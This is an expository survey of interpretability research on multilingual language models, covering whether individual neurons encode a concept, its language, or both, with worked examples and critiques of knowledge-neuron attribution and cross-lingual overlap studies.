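# Neurons that encode a concept together with the language it is expressed in

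## What it means for a neuron to encode a concept, a language or both

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in many languages, using one set of parameters for all of them. It can complete both "The capital of France is" and the German equivalent, "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist". Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, want to know whether the model uses the same internal parts for both. The model could store the fact once, in parts that work for every language, or store it separately for each language, or have some parts that respond to the fact and the language together.

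A model's answers alone do not show whether it stores a fact once for all languages or separately for each. *Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) tested mBERT, a model pretrained on the 104 largest Wikipedias, on the same set of facts in several languages. On prompts for the country where something was created, mBERT's most frequent answer was Japan in English, Germany in German, Italy in Italian and the Netherlands in Dutch. Kassner and colleagues took results like these to suggest that mBERT does not store its knowledge in a form common to all languages. That is a reasonable reading, but a bias toward Italian words late in the computation could also override a fact stored in a shared form, and the model could give the same answer in two languages while storing it twice. Distinguishing these possibilities requires looking inside the model, and single neurons are the natural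 place to start.

### The neuron and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which then processes each position separately. Both take the vectors as input and add their outputs to them. The vector after each layer is therefore its previous value plus the attention output and the MLP output, a running sum called the residual stream (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

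The MLP's contribution is itself a sum, with one term per neuron. If x is the vector that the MLP reads, then, leaving out constant terms,

FF(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … 

Each neuron has a detecting vector k and an output vector v. The dot product x·k measures how far the residual stream points in the direction that the neuron detects. In the simplest case, the function f replaces negative results with zero. The output of f is the neuron's activation, a single number. The neuron multiplies v by this number and adds the result to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) called the two vectors a key and a value, because the layer resembles a memory in which a matching key retrieves a stored item. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also starts from this formula,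 and *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as this pair of vectors.

Llama, Gemma and other recent models use a more complicated neuron with two detecting vectors, called the gate and the linear input. The neuron passes the gate's reading through a smooth function, then multiplies the result by the linear input's reading. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that this product can be strongly negative. When it is, the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it, so it can make a word more likely in one context and less likely in another.

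One neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer English model and retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Some patterns involved wording, such as a text ending in "substitutes", and others involved topic, such as television shows. One neuron in layer 6 combined the two, with texts that were about the military and ended in "base" or "bases".

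A common explanation is superposition, which Gerstner and Schütze trace to 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues. On this account, the features a model represents correspond to directions in the residual stream that overlap because they are not at right angles. A detecting vector that lines up with one feature will therefore partly line up with others. In multilingual research, this means a neuron that fires for Paris may also fire for something unrelated, and a test that includes only capital cities will not reveal the second response.

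This is a reason to be cautious about single neurons, but not to give up on them. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce nearly all of its behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. When they traced how the chat version of the model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found several neurons associated with the word or idea "capital". One in layer 3 is described as specific to English, and another in layer 4 as multilingual. A language model wrote these descriptions, and a second model selected among them by how well they predicted the neuron's activations. The labels are plausible, but nobody had yet checked how the two neurons respond to the same question in a second language.

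### Facts as triples, and parallel prompts

To ask a model the same question in a second language, researchers need facts in a form that translates, and they usually write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example (Tanzania, capital, Dodoma). The matching prompt is "The capital of Tanzania is", and researchers usually count the model as knowing the fact if it answers "Dodoma". An experimenter can replace Tanzania with France and keep the relation, or keep the country and ask for its language instead. The triple also shows that "concept" is ambiguous, because a neuron active on "The capital of France is" might respond to France, to the relation, or to Paris.

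Parallel prompts express the same triple in different languages. The largest widely used collection is mLAMA, which Kassner and colleagues built by translating an English set of 37,498 triples into 52 other languages. They translated the sentence templates, such as "[X] is the capital of [Y]", with Google Translate and took the names from Wikidata and Google's knowledge graph. Many names had no entry in many languages, so each language has on average only 43% of the triples.

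Two mLAMA prompts for the same fact can differ in grammaticality as well as in language, because assembling sentences from parts can cause errors in languages that inflect their words. In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich (2025) give the example of the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya, for whom the Russian template supplies the masculine form of "was born". They compared mLAMA's assembled prompts with whole-sentence translations on Llama 2 7B. With whole sentences, the share of facts for which the model ranked the right answer first rose from 58% to 67% in Czech and from 51% to 59% in Russian, but did not change in Croatian. Kassner and colleagues had earlier corrected templates by hand in three languages and seen little improvement. They used mBERT, which fills in blanks, while Llama 2 continues a text from left to right,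 and this may explain the different results.

### Four kinds of selectivity

With parallel prompts in hand, one can record a neuron's activation for several concepts in several languages and arrange the numbers in a table. Write a(c,l) for the activation on concept c in language l. It always splits into four terms:

a(c,l) = m + A(c) + B(l) + G(c,l)

Here m is the average over the whole table. A(c) is the average for concept c across languages, minus m. B(l) is the average for language l across concepts, minus m. G(c,l), which statisticians call the interaction, is the part of the activation for concept c in language l that is left after adding up m and the separate effects of the concept and the language.

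The terms give four cases.

- *Concept only*: A varies, while B and G are zero. The neuron tells Paris from Rome and is indifferent to the language.
- *Language only*: B varies, while A and G are zero. The neuron tells German from English whatever the text is about.
- *Additive*: A and B both vary and G is zero. The neuron prefers a concept and prefers a language, and the two preferences sum.
- *Conjunctive*: the neuron responds to one combination of concept and language and to nothing else in the table. G is then not zero.

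Here is an invented example with two cities and two languages. The numbers are not measurements from any model.

| Neuron | Paris, English | Paris, German | Rome, English | Rome, German | m | A(Paris) | B(English) | G(Paris, English) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept only | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Language only | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Additive | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
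| Conjunctive | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

With only two cities and two languages, A(Rome) is A(Paris) with the sign reversed, and B(German) is B(English) with the sign reversed.

The additive neuron's overall average is 3. Paris averages 4, so A(Paris) = 1, and English averages 4, so B(English) = 1. The prediction for Paris in English is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which is the actual activation. The other three predictions also match the actual activations: 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 for Paris in German, 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 for Rome in English, and 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 for Rome in German. G is therefore 0 for all four combinations.

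The conjunctive neuron's average activation is 1. Its average is 2 for Paris, so A(Paris) = 1, and 0 for English, so B(English) = −1. For Paris in German, the overall average and the two effects add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, but the activation is 4, so G = 1. For Paris in English, they add up to 1, but the activation is 0, so G = −1. Rome in English gives G = 1 and Rome in German gives G = −1. A quicker way to check for a nonzero G is to see whether the effect of language differs between concepts. Switching from English to German lowers the additive neuron by 2 for both cities, but it raises the conjunctive neuron by 4 for Paris and doesn't change it for Rome.

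A and B are not zero for the conjunctive neuron, so someone who looked only at averages would describe it the same way as an additive neuron, as preferring Paris and preferring German.

A single neuron can compute a conjunction. Suppose the residual stream carries one direction for Paris and another for German text, each of which adds 4 to the neuron's input, while a constant subtracts 4. The input is 4 for Paris in German, 0 for Paris in English, 0 for Rome in German and −4 for Rome in English. These inputs are additive, but replacing negative numbers with zero turns them into 4, 0, 0 and 0, the conjunctive row of the table. A gated neuron can compute the conjunction more directly because it multiplies two readings, so the gate can detect German while the linear input detects Paris. Gerstner and Schütze describe a class of neurons that works this way, including one whose gate opens only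 when a verb is likely to come next.

A non-zero G does not by itself make a neuron conjunctive in the strict sense. A neuron whose activations in the two languages are 5 and 3 for Paris and 1 and 1 for Rome has an interaction, but it responds to Paris in both languages. The vocabulary comes from neuroscience, where it is used more loosely. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) uses "conjunctive coding" for interactions in general. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* (Taylor and Xu, 2024) treats a cell that responds to a single combination as one familiar form of interaction among several. The strict sense is more useful for factual recall, because only a strictly conjunctive neuron cannot help recall the same fact in another language.

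Terms estimated from real activations are never exactly zero, so a study needs a rule for deciding when to treat a term as present. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, recorded brain cells in monkeys that had to remember where a stimulus appeared. They used a two-way analysis of variance, which compares each term with the variation between repeated trials. Their categories match the four cases, except that they put all interactions in one class. Of 404 prefrontal cells, 35 showed a significant interaction.

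The same test needs a substitute for repeated trials when applied to a language model, because the same prompt produces the same activation each time. Several wordings of each fact would work, but mLAMA has only one query per fact, as *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) notes in introducing a dataset with several rephrasings in each of seven languages. With a single wording, G includes the effects of anything peculiar to that prompt, such as the grammatical errors that Semenov and Sennrich describe. For example, a neuron that reacts to a masculine verb beside a woman's name will appear to react to that woman in Russian.

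The choice of languages also matters. "Paris" has the same spelling in English and German, so a neuron that merely detects those five letters would look concept-only in the table above. Testing it in a language with another script would reveal the mistake. Yona and colleagues searched Qwen2.5-7B for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to "Paris", then repeated the search with the name as other languages write it, and found the same neuron. This is good evidence that the neuron doesn't merely detect a spelling, but it doesn't show whether the neuron responds equally in each language, since a neuron can rank first in every language and still have a sizeable B.

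### What a neuron detects and what it writes

The four cases describe a neuron's activation, which depends only on its detecting side. The neuron's output vector consists of different weights and need not have the same relation to language.

A neuron might respond to the capital of Italy equally in English and German, but have an output vector that raises the score of "Rome" without changing the score of the German "Rom". Its activation encodes only the concept, but its effect is specific to English, so on a German prompt other parts of the model have to supply "Rom" or outweigh "Rome". Conversely, a neuron might activate only on the German word "Rom" and add a vector that represents the city in any language, for later layers to use.

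Geva and colleagues developed a simple way to rank the whole vocabulary by how strongly a neuron promotes each token. They multiplied the neuron's output vector by the matrix that the model uses to score tokens at the end. They then compared the top-ranked token with the one that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. Asking which language's word a neuron promotes therefore makes sense mainly in the upper layers. In lower layers, a neuron's output may not resemble any word, and it affects the answer through the layers that follow.

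Still, what a neuron detects is often related to what it writes. Across 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend to write a direction close to one they detect, while neurons in later layers tend to remove what they detect. A neuron can also write a related concept, such as Dublin when it detects Ireland. Arora and colleagues examined a neuron in layer 23 whose automatic description is the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. The description doesn't name a city, but in most of their examples, rescaling this one activation alone changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

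Counting active neurons measures only what the neurons detect. Switching a neuron off, or estimating how much it contributed to an answer, gives a result that also depends on its output vector. A neuron can therefore be active in both languages but matter for the answer in only one, so two careful studies can classify it differently.

### Two meanings of "language-independent"

Published work uses "language-independent" in two opposite senses. Chen and colleagues locate the neurons behind a fact in each language and call those that appear in every language "language-independent knowledge neurons". Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, call a fact "language-independent" when the model represents it with distinct neurons in each language. Both groups report examples in mBERT. Kassner and colleagues use the term in the first sense, and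 *One Mind, Many Tongues* uses "language-agnostic" instead.

The terms "shared" and "separate" are clearer. A neuron is shared if it responds to, or contributes to, the same fact in several languages. A fact is separate if each language has its own neurons for it, such as one conjunctive neuron for the English version and another for the German. Neither term fits additive neurons well. The additive neuron in the table has an activation of 5 for Paris in English and 3 in German, so it counts as shared with a threshold of 2 but as an English neuron with a threshold of 4.

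## Attribution studies that trace the same fact to neurons in several languages

Attribution methods score each neuron by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer, rather than by how active it is. Researchers can use these scores to check whether the neurons that score highly on "The capital of China is" also score highly on its Chinese translation. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the method and the term "knowledge neuron" in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They worked only in English, with BERT, a model that predicts missing words.

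### Integrated gradients for a single neuron

Take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", with the answer "Dublin". Run the model normally and note the activation w̄ of one neuron at the position of the blank. Now let P(w) be the probability of "Dublin" when an experimenter fixes that neuron at the value w. The neuron's attribution score is

Attr = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where P′ is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes as the activation changes. As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron goes from zero to its actual value. In practice Dai and colleagues take 20 equal steps, measure the gradient at each one, average the 20 gradients and multiply the average by w̄.

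In a smaller example with invented numbers, a neuron has an activation of 4, and the gradients at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.05, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.03. Their average is 0.075, and multiplying by 4 gives a score of 0.30, so the neuron adds about 30 percentage points to the probability of "Dublin". Using only the gradient at the actual activation would give 0.03 × 4 = 0.12, which is too low because most of the neuron's effect comes at lower activations, before the curve flattens.

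When only one neuron's activation varies, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), so the score is the drop in probability from setting that neuron to zero. But the reported running time, 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, is far too short for a separate calculation on each of BERT's 36,864 neurons, so Dai and colleagues presumably varied many neurons together. In that case, a score is one neuron's share of a joint effect and depends on which other neurons varied with it.

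For each prompt, the researchers kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. Some of these might respond to the wording rather than the fact, so they compared several wordings of each fact, using 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts. They kept neurons that appeared for more than 70% of the wordings, then adjusted this percentage for each relation until the average number of neurons was between two and five. They ended with an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Because the procedure aims for a number in that range, the average is little evidence of how compactly BERT stores a fact.

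The interventions are better evidence. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29% of its original value, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues chose neurons by how active they were, setting them to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. So some of the neurons found for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland probably have more to do with capitals than with Ireland.

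### Comparing English and Chinese

Chen and colleagues applied the idea to two multilingual models, mBERT and mGPT, using mLAMA prompts in English and Chinese. mGPT generates text from left to right and covers 61 languages.

They replaced one word of the prompt at a time with a marker that carries little meaning (the blank marker in mBERT and the end-of-text marker in mGPT). They used the neuron's activation on the altered prompt, rather than zero, as its starting value. They then added up the scores from all the replacements and divided by the total for the neuron's layer. The resulting score measures what the neuron contributes compared with a prompt that lacks a word, which may differ from the effect of setting the neuron to zero. Dividing by the layer's total also makes scores harder to compare between layers, because a minor neuron in a layer with little influence can score as high as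 an important neuron elsewhere.

Attribution scores are generally larger in some languages than in others, so Chen and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, a fraction of the highest score for the prompt in that language. They counted a neuron as shared if it scored above the threshold in both languages. Knowledge neurons for a single language lay mainly in mBERT's final layers but in the early, middle and final layers of mGPT. In both models, the shared neurons were concentrated in the last one or two layers.

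With a relative threshold, the highest-scoring neuron always passes, however little it contributes. Chen and colleagues note that the method can find neurons for the correct answer even when the model gives a wrong one, so finding shared neurons for a fact does not establish that the model can recall it in either language.

### What the cross-lingual scores measure

Chen and colleagues tested the neurons by suppressing or amplifying their activations and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. They call this "cross-lingual editing", although it changes no weights and writes no new fact into the model. Their measure divides the average change for the fact in question by the average change for a randomly chosen fact of a different type. They calculate this ratio separately for suppression and amplification, then add the two. Neurons that affected both facts equally would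 score 1 + 1 = 2, so a score near 2 means that the neurons have almost no specific connection to the fact.

| Facts tested in | Neurons changed | mBERT | mGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Shared | 2.359 | 2.542 |
| English | Found in the other language | 2.139 | 2.400 |
| English | Both languages' neurons, in sequence | 3.800 | 4.285 |
| Chinese | Shared | 7.175 | 8.868 |
| Chinese | Found in the other language | 2.292 | 2.350 |
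| Chinese | Both languages' neurons, in sequence | 4.092 | 3.654 |

In the Chinese results, the shared neurons affected the right fact about four times as much as an unrelated one, while neurons found in the other language affected both almost equally. Each language's full set should also contain the shared neurons, so its other neurons apparently disturb unrelated facts about as much as the right one.

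In English, the shared neurons scored only a little above 2, and editing the neurons of both languages in sequence worked much better. Chen and colleagues do not mention this in their discussion, where they write that sequential editing "might underperform" and give the percentages only for Chinese.

The English result is more striking when compared with their earlier test, in which they found and changed neurons in the same language. English neurons scored 4.035 in mBERT and 5.603 in mGPT on English facts. Keeping only those that also passed in Chinese reduced the scores to 2.359 and 2.542, so most of the fact-specific effect in English seems to come from neurons that were not identified with the Chinese prompts. The corresponding Chinese score fell proportionally less in mBERT, from 10.285 to 7.175, and rose in mGPT, from 7.859 to 8.868.

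These ratios don't show how large the effects are. A ratio of 4 could come from changes of 20 and 5 percentage points, or of 0.2 and 0.05. The comparison fact also involves a different relation, so neurons that handle capitals in general would score well on Beijing even if they contained nothing about China. A stricter test would compare Beijing with another capital.

### More languages and several wordings

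Rewording a prompt can change which neurons score highly, so with only one prompt per language, the sets of neurons found for two languages may fail to overlap for reasons unrelated to language. *One Mind, Many Tongues*, by several of the same researchers, addresses this with a method called MATRICE and its dataset of rephrased prompts, RML-LAMA.

RML-LAMA has 7,849 facts from 8 relations in Chinese, English, French, Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean. It has more than 170,000 queries, or about three wordings per fact in each language. The team generated the wordings with Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, and regenerated low-quality ones.

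For each neuron and language, MATRICE takes the attribution scores on the different wordings and calculates

s = α₁ × (mean score) − α₂ × (standard deviation)

where α₁ and α₂ are weights that the experimenter chooses. Suppose that one neuron scores 0.3 on each of three wordings and another scores 0.9, 0 and 0. Both have a mean of 0.3, but the second has a standard deviation of 0.42. With both weights at 1, the first gets 0.3 and the second −0.12. The method therefore prefers a neuron that contributes under every wording, although a standard deviation from three wordings is only a rough estimate.

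MATRICE then does the same across languages. It rescales the values of s and, for each neuron, subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation from their mean. It keeps the neurons whose result exceeds a fraction of the highest result. Unlike a plain intersection, this in principle penalises a neuron that contributes much more in some languages than in others.

The rescaling formula, as printed, is flawed because it discards the size of the differences between a neuron's language scores. For each neuron, it subtracts the lowest of the seven scores and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest, so the best language always becomes 1 and the worst 0. A neuron with 0.50 in six languages and 0.49 in Korean gets the same rescaled values as one with 0.50 in six languages and 0 in Korean. If the software follows the formula, MATRICE cannot distinguish an almost evenly shared neuron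 from one that plays no part in Korean. Rescaling across all neurons within each language would avoid this, and may be what the team intended.

The team tested MATRICE on mBERT, mGPT, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. As in the two-language work, the last few layers held a large share of the selected neurons, though the three left-to-right models also had some in the early and middle layers. Setting the neurons to zero consistently lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. These effects were generally larger than with Chen and colleagues' method, although randomly chosen neurons did better in a few cases.

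A further comparison tested the two corrections separately. Neurons found with only one wording per fact had 82.5% to 86.5% of the full method's effect, depending on the model. Neurons found with several wordings but a plain intersection over languages had 90.5% to 93.5%. Using several wordings therefore mattered more than the treatment of languages, which suggests that a good part of the instability in the two-language work came from relying on one prompt.

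Amplification could also correct wrong answers. The team doubled the activations of the relevant neurons on questions that the models had initially got wrong in Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean. For Finnish questions about membership of organisations, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 0 to 45%, compared with 28% for neurons found by the earlier method. This test is not fully independent of the selection method, which uses the known correct answer to choose neurons that raise its probability. Amplifying those neurons should therefore make that answer more likely.

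In another experiment, the team trained the model on facts it had gotten wrong, updating only the weights of the selected neurons. They compared this with training all weights and with training an equal number of random neurons. The table gives Llama 3's accuracy, in percent, on these new facts and on old ones it had answered correctly.

| Weights trained | English, new | English, old | Korean, new | Korean, old |
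| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 75.42 | 25.36 | 34.28 |
| Random neurons | 64.29 | 72.17 | 29.37 | 33.41 |
| Neurons from the two-language method | 81.47 | 79.28 | 36.38 | 35.29 |
| MATRICE neurons | 98.26 | 86.39 | 44.39 | 39.27 |

In English, training the MATRICE neurons taught the model nearly all of the new facts and damaged the old ones least. Training them also worked best in Korean, but the model learned fewer than half of the new facts and lost more than half of the old ones. Training all the weights taught the model 100% of the new facts in English but only 25% in Korean, which would make sense if the training text was in English and the Korean figures measured transfer. The experiment suggests that these neurons are a good place to add facts, but it doesn't establish that the model had stored its existing facts there.

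### What can pass an intersection

An additive neuron, which sums its preferences for a concept and a language, can pass the threshold in every language. For example, a neuron might score 0.10 on an English prompt and 0.03 on its Chinese translation, where the highest scores are 0.20 in English and 0.05 in Chinese. If each threshold is 0.2 times the highest score, the thresholds are 0.04 and 0.01, and the neuron passes both. It counts as language-independent even though it contributes more than three times as much in English. An intersection can therefore support the claim that a neuron contributes in both languages, but it can't show that the neuron is unaffected by the language.

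The test can also miss neurons that are shared. If noise in the wording gives such a neuron an 80% chance of passing in each language, independently of the others, it has a 64% chance of passing in both of two languages and only a 21% chance of passing in all seven of seven. The set of neurons that pass in every language therefore shrinks as languages are added, even if the neurons don't change. A small set of shared neurons in a seven-language study is not by itself evidence that the model stores facts separately for each language.

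A neuron that matters for almost every prompt will also pass this test. Researchers can detect such neurons by checking whether they appear for unrelated facts, as Chen and colleagues do with their success ratio. By that measure, the shared neurons are clearly not just general-purpose in Chinese, but they may be in English.

### How a last-layer neuron can serve two words

The shared neurons lie surprisingly close to the output. "Beijing" and its Chinese form are different tokens, and no later layer can convert a common representation in the last layer into the right word for each language. One might therefore expect shared neurons in the middle of the network and language-specific ones at the end.

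A little algebra makes the result less mysterious. Suppose that the model scores each token t by taking the dot product of the residual stream with a vector uₜ for that token. A last-layer neuron with output vector v and activation a then adds a(v·uₜ) to the token's score. Leaving out the normalisation step before scoring, the effect of a small increase in a on the log probability of the answer y is

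v·u_y − Σₜ pₜ(v·uₜ)

where pₜ is the current probability of token t. The first term is the neuron's push toward the answer, and the second is its average push over the vocabulary, weighted by probability. A neuron gets a positive score whenever the first exceeds the second. mBERT applies one more learned transformation before it scores tokens, so there the formula is only a guide.

One possibility is that v points partly toward both words. The neuron would then promote both "Beijing" and its Chinese form on every prompt, while other parts of the model determine the output language. This possibility best fits the phrase "language-independent knowledge".

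But the neuron may have no particular connection to Beijing. Suppose that "Beijing" and "the" each have a probability of 0.4 after an English prompt, and a neuron halves the weight of "the". When the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, "Beijing" rises to 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If the same neuron also suppresses a common Chinese function word, it will raise the probability of the correct answer on the Chinese prompt too, and attribution will count it as a shared knowledge neuron. Attribution would also count a neuron that promotes place names generally in both scripts, since it would raise the probability of "Beijing" along with the others.

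Chen and colleagues report only the probability of the correct answer, which does not distinguish these explanations. Ranking the vocabulary by each shared neuron's output vector would help, at least in left-to-right models, as would checking which other words lose probability when the neuron is active.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

The doubt also applies to monolingual models. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar. They used a thousand English sentence templates to look for the neurons behind BERT's choice between the singular "this" or "that" and the plural "these" or "those". They found one neuron for the plural, which appeared for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those", and another for the singular. Both were in the top layers, where the neurons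 for facts also lie.

Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of "two", "both" and "several", so the neuron is related to grammatical number. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which tends to occur with plurals but is grammatical with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of which tokens occur together, and that it is a mistake to call these patterns knowledge.

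They also point out that changing the neurons seldom changes the answer. In their grammar tests, changing them reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. For facts, they cite earlier results in which changing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

The second argument is weaker, because a neuron can contribute to recall without being able to change the top answer alone. If an answer starts at a probability of 0.90, a relative drop of 29% leaves it at 0.64, which still ranks first. The grammar result is harder to rebut, because Dai and colleagues had used multiple wordings to filter out neurons that respond to syntax. A neuron for plurals is still identified across a thousand different contexts, so a neuron that only predicts that a place name comes next could still be identified across three paraphrases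 and a translation into Chinese.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) came closest to a reply in *Knowledge Localization*, and conceded a good deal. For each fact, they calculated what proportion of all the neurons found appeared for more than one English wording. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts fell below the threshold for having a consistent set of neurons under all three attribution methods. The threshold is a choice, but the average proportions don't depend much on it. Even among the facts classed as consistent, fewer than 20% of the neurons recurred across wordings.

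Chen and colleagues kept the idea of knowledge neurons in this later work, but proposed that the neurons belong to a query rather than to a fact. In their account, a fact has several possible sets of neurons, and attention selects one depending on the wording of the query.

A translation alters a prompt at least as much as a paraphrase does, so some difference between the English and Chinese neurons is expected even if language plays no special part. The useful comparison is between the overlap across languages and the overlap among wordings within one language. If two English paraphrases share 15% of their neurons and an English–Chinese pair shares 14%, the model is treating Chinese much like another wording. If the English–Chinese overlap is only 2%, language itself probably makes a difference. MATRICE uses variation among wordings to lower a neuron's score, but does not make this comparison.

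The method remains in use. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) used the technique that Chen and colleagues developed for multilingual models as its baseline for finding knowledge neurons, judging it the most precise, although it argues that learned features are better units of analysis than neurons. *Truth Neurons* (2025) applied integrated gradients to study how models tell true statements from false ones. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found that switching off 3,000 neurons identified from English prompts for a relation lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in nearly all of five other languages. That result does not rely on an intersection, but it concerns relations such as "capital of" rather than single facts.

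*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) poses a more direct challenge by repeating the attribution procedure of Dai and colleagues on the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer English model, with 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were among the 20 with the highest attribution scores for at least 16 of the prompts, whether the answer was "Paris", "Jupiter" or "Au". Setting a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh argues that these neurons adjust the model's predictions in general, largely by pushing them toward function words, and that the facts reach the last layer through attention.

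The overlap among prompts is a good reason for suspicion, but the 8-point rise does not show that Dai and colleagues were wrong. Under their formula, setting a single neuron with a positive score to zero must lower the answer's probability. The rise must therefore come from interactions among the 20 neurons, from moving many neurons together when calculating the scores, or from a ranking that includes large negative scores. Dai and colleagues also found almost no shared neurons between facts with different relations. They used BERT and filtered by paraphrase, and Balogh leaves open whether his account applies to BERT. His result matters most for left-to-right models such as mGPT, whose shared neurons are concentrated in the same layers where he found neurons that serve almost any prompt.

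## Counts of how many neurons translated facts activate in common

A simpler approach than attribution leaves the correct answer out of the calculation. Researchers run the model on the same fact in two languages, list the neurons that respond most distinctively in each run, and count how many are on both lists. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one:

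J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two lists each have k neurons and share m of them, their Jaccard similarity is J = m / (2k − m). Two lists of 50 neurons that share 25 have a similarity of 25/75, or 0.33, even though half of each list is shared.

### Ranking neurons by how unusual their activation is

Zhao and colleagues counted the neurons in mBERT that translations of the same fact activate in common. They used mLAMA facts that mBERT completed correctly, in the 30 languages where it did best. Even in those languages, this is a small selection, since mBERT got 19% of the English prompts right and 6.5% of the Chinese ones.

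Choosing neurons by activation alone would favour those active on every prompt. Zhao and colleagues instead used PROBELESS, a ranking method that Antverg and Belinkov devised for grammar in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021). To find the units that respond to grammatical number, for example, PROBELESS averages each unit's value separately over singular and plural words, then ranks the units by the size of the difference between the two averages. For a property with more than two values, it adds up the differences between all pairs of averages. The method is called PROBELESS because it needs no probe, a classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations.

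Zhao and colleagues adapted this to single facts. They took the activations at the blank and compared each fact with other correctly predicted facts that have the same relation. The neurons whose activations deviate most from the average are the "active" neurons for that fact. The term is a little misleading, because a neuron with unusually low activation on a prompt can rank as high as one with unusually high activation.

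If a neuron's activation is written as a(c,l) = m + A(c) + B(l) + G(c,l), its average over all the facts in language l is m + B(l). Subtracting this average leaves A(c) + G(c,l), which removes the neuron's general preference for a language. For example, if an additive neuron has activations of 5 for Paris and 3 for Rome in English, and 3 for Paris and 1 for Rome in German, its activation for Paris is 1 above the average in both languages. The method therefore treats additive neurons as shared, which a fixed activation threshold might not. The removal is exact only if the averages cover the same facts in both languages, and mBERT gets different facts right in different languages.

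### What a similarity of 0.24 amounts to

Zhao and colleagues took the top 50 neurons for each fact in each language and calculated the Jaccard similarity for every pair of languages, averaging over the facts that mBERT predicted correctly in both. The overall average was 0.24, and the average for English and Chinese was 0.21. Two sets of 50 neurons with m in common have a Jaccard similarity of m / (100 − m), so 0.24 corresponds to about 19 shared neurons and 0.21 to about 17.

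Two random lists would also have some neurons in common. If each list contains 50 neurons drawn at random from N, the expected overlap is 50 × 50 / N. Zhao and colleagues do not state N, but the possible values lead to the same conclusion.

| Units in the ranking | N | Expected in common | Approximate Jaccard similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer's output vector | 768 | 3.3 | 0.034 |
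| Output vectors of all 12 layers | 9,216 | 0.27 | 0.003 |
| MLP neurons of all 12 layers | 36,864 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |

The last row is the most likely, since the method description begins with the MLP formula. In every case, 19 is far more than chance would produce.

Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) had already run a formal test of this kind for grammar in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*. For each of 43 languages, they looked for the 50 units that best reveal a grammatical category, such as number or tense. These units are entries in the last layer's output vector, not MLP neurons. On average, two languages shared about 10 of the 50 units, but in mBERT the overlap was statistically significant for only about 14% of the comparisons.

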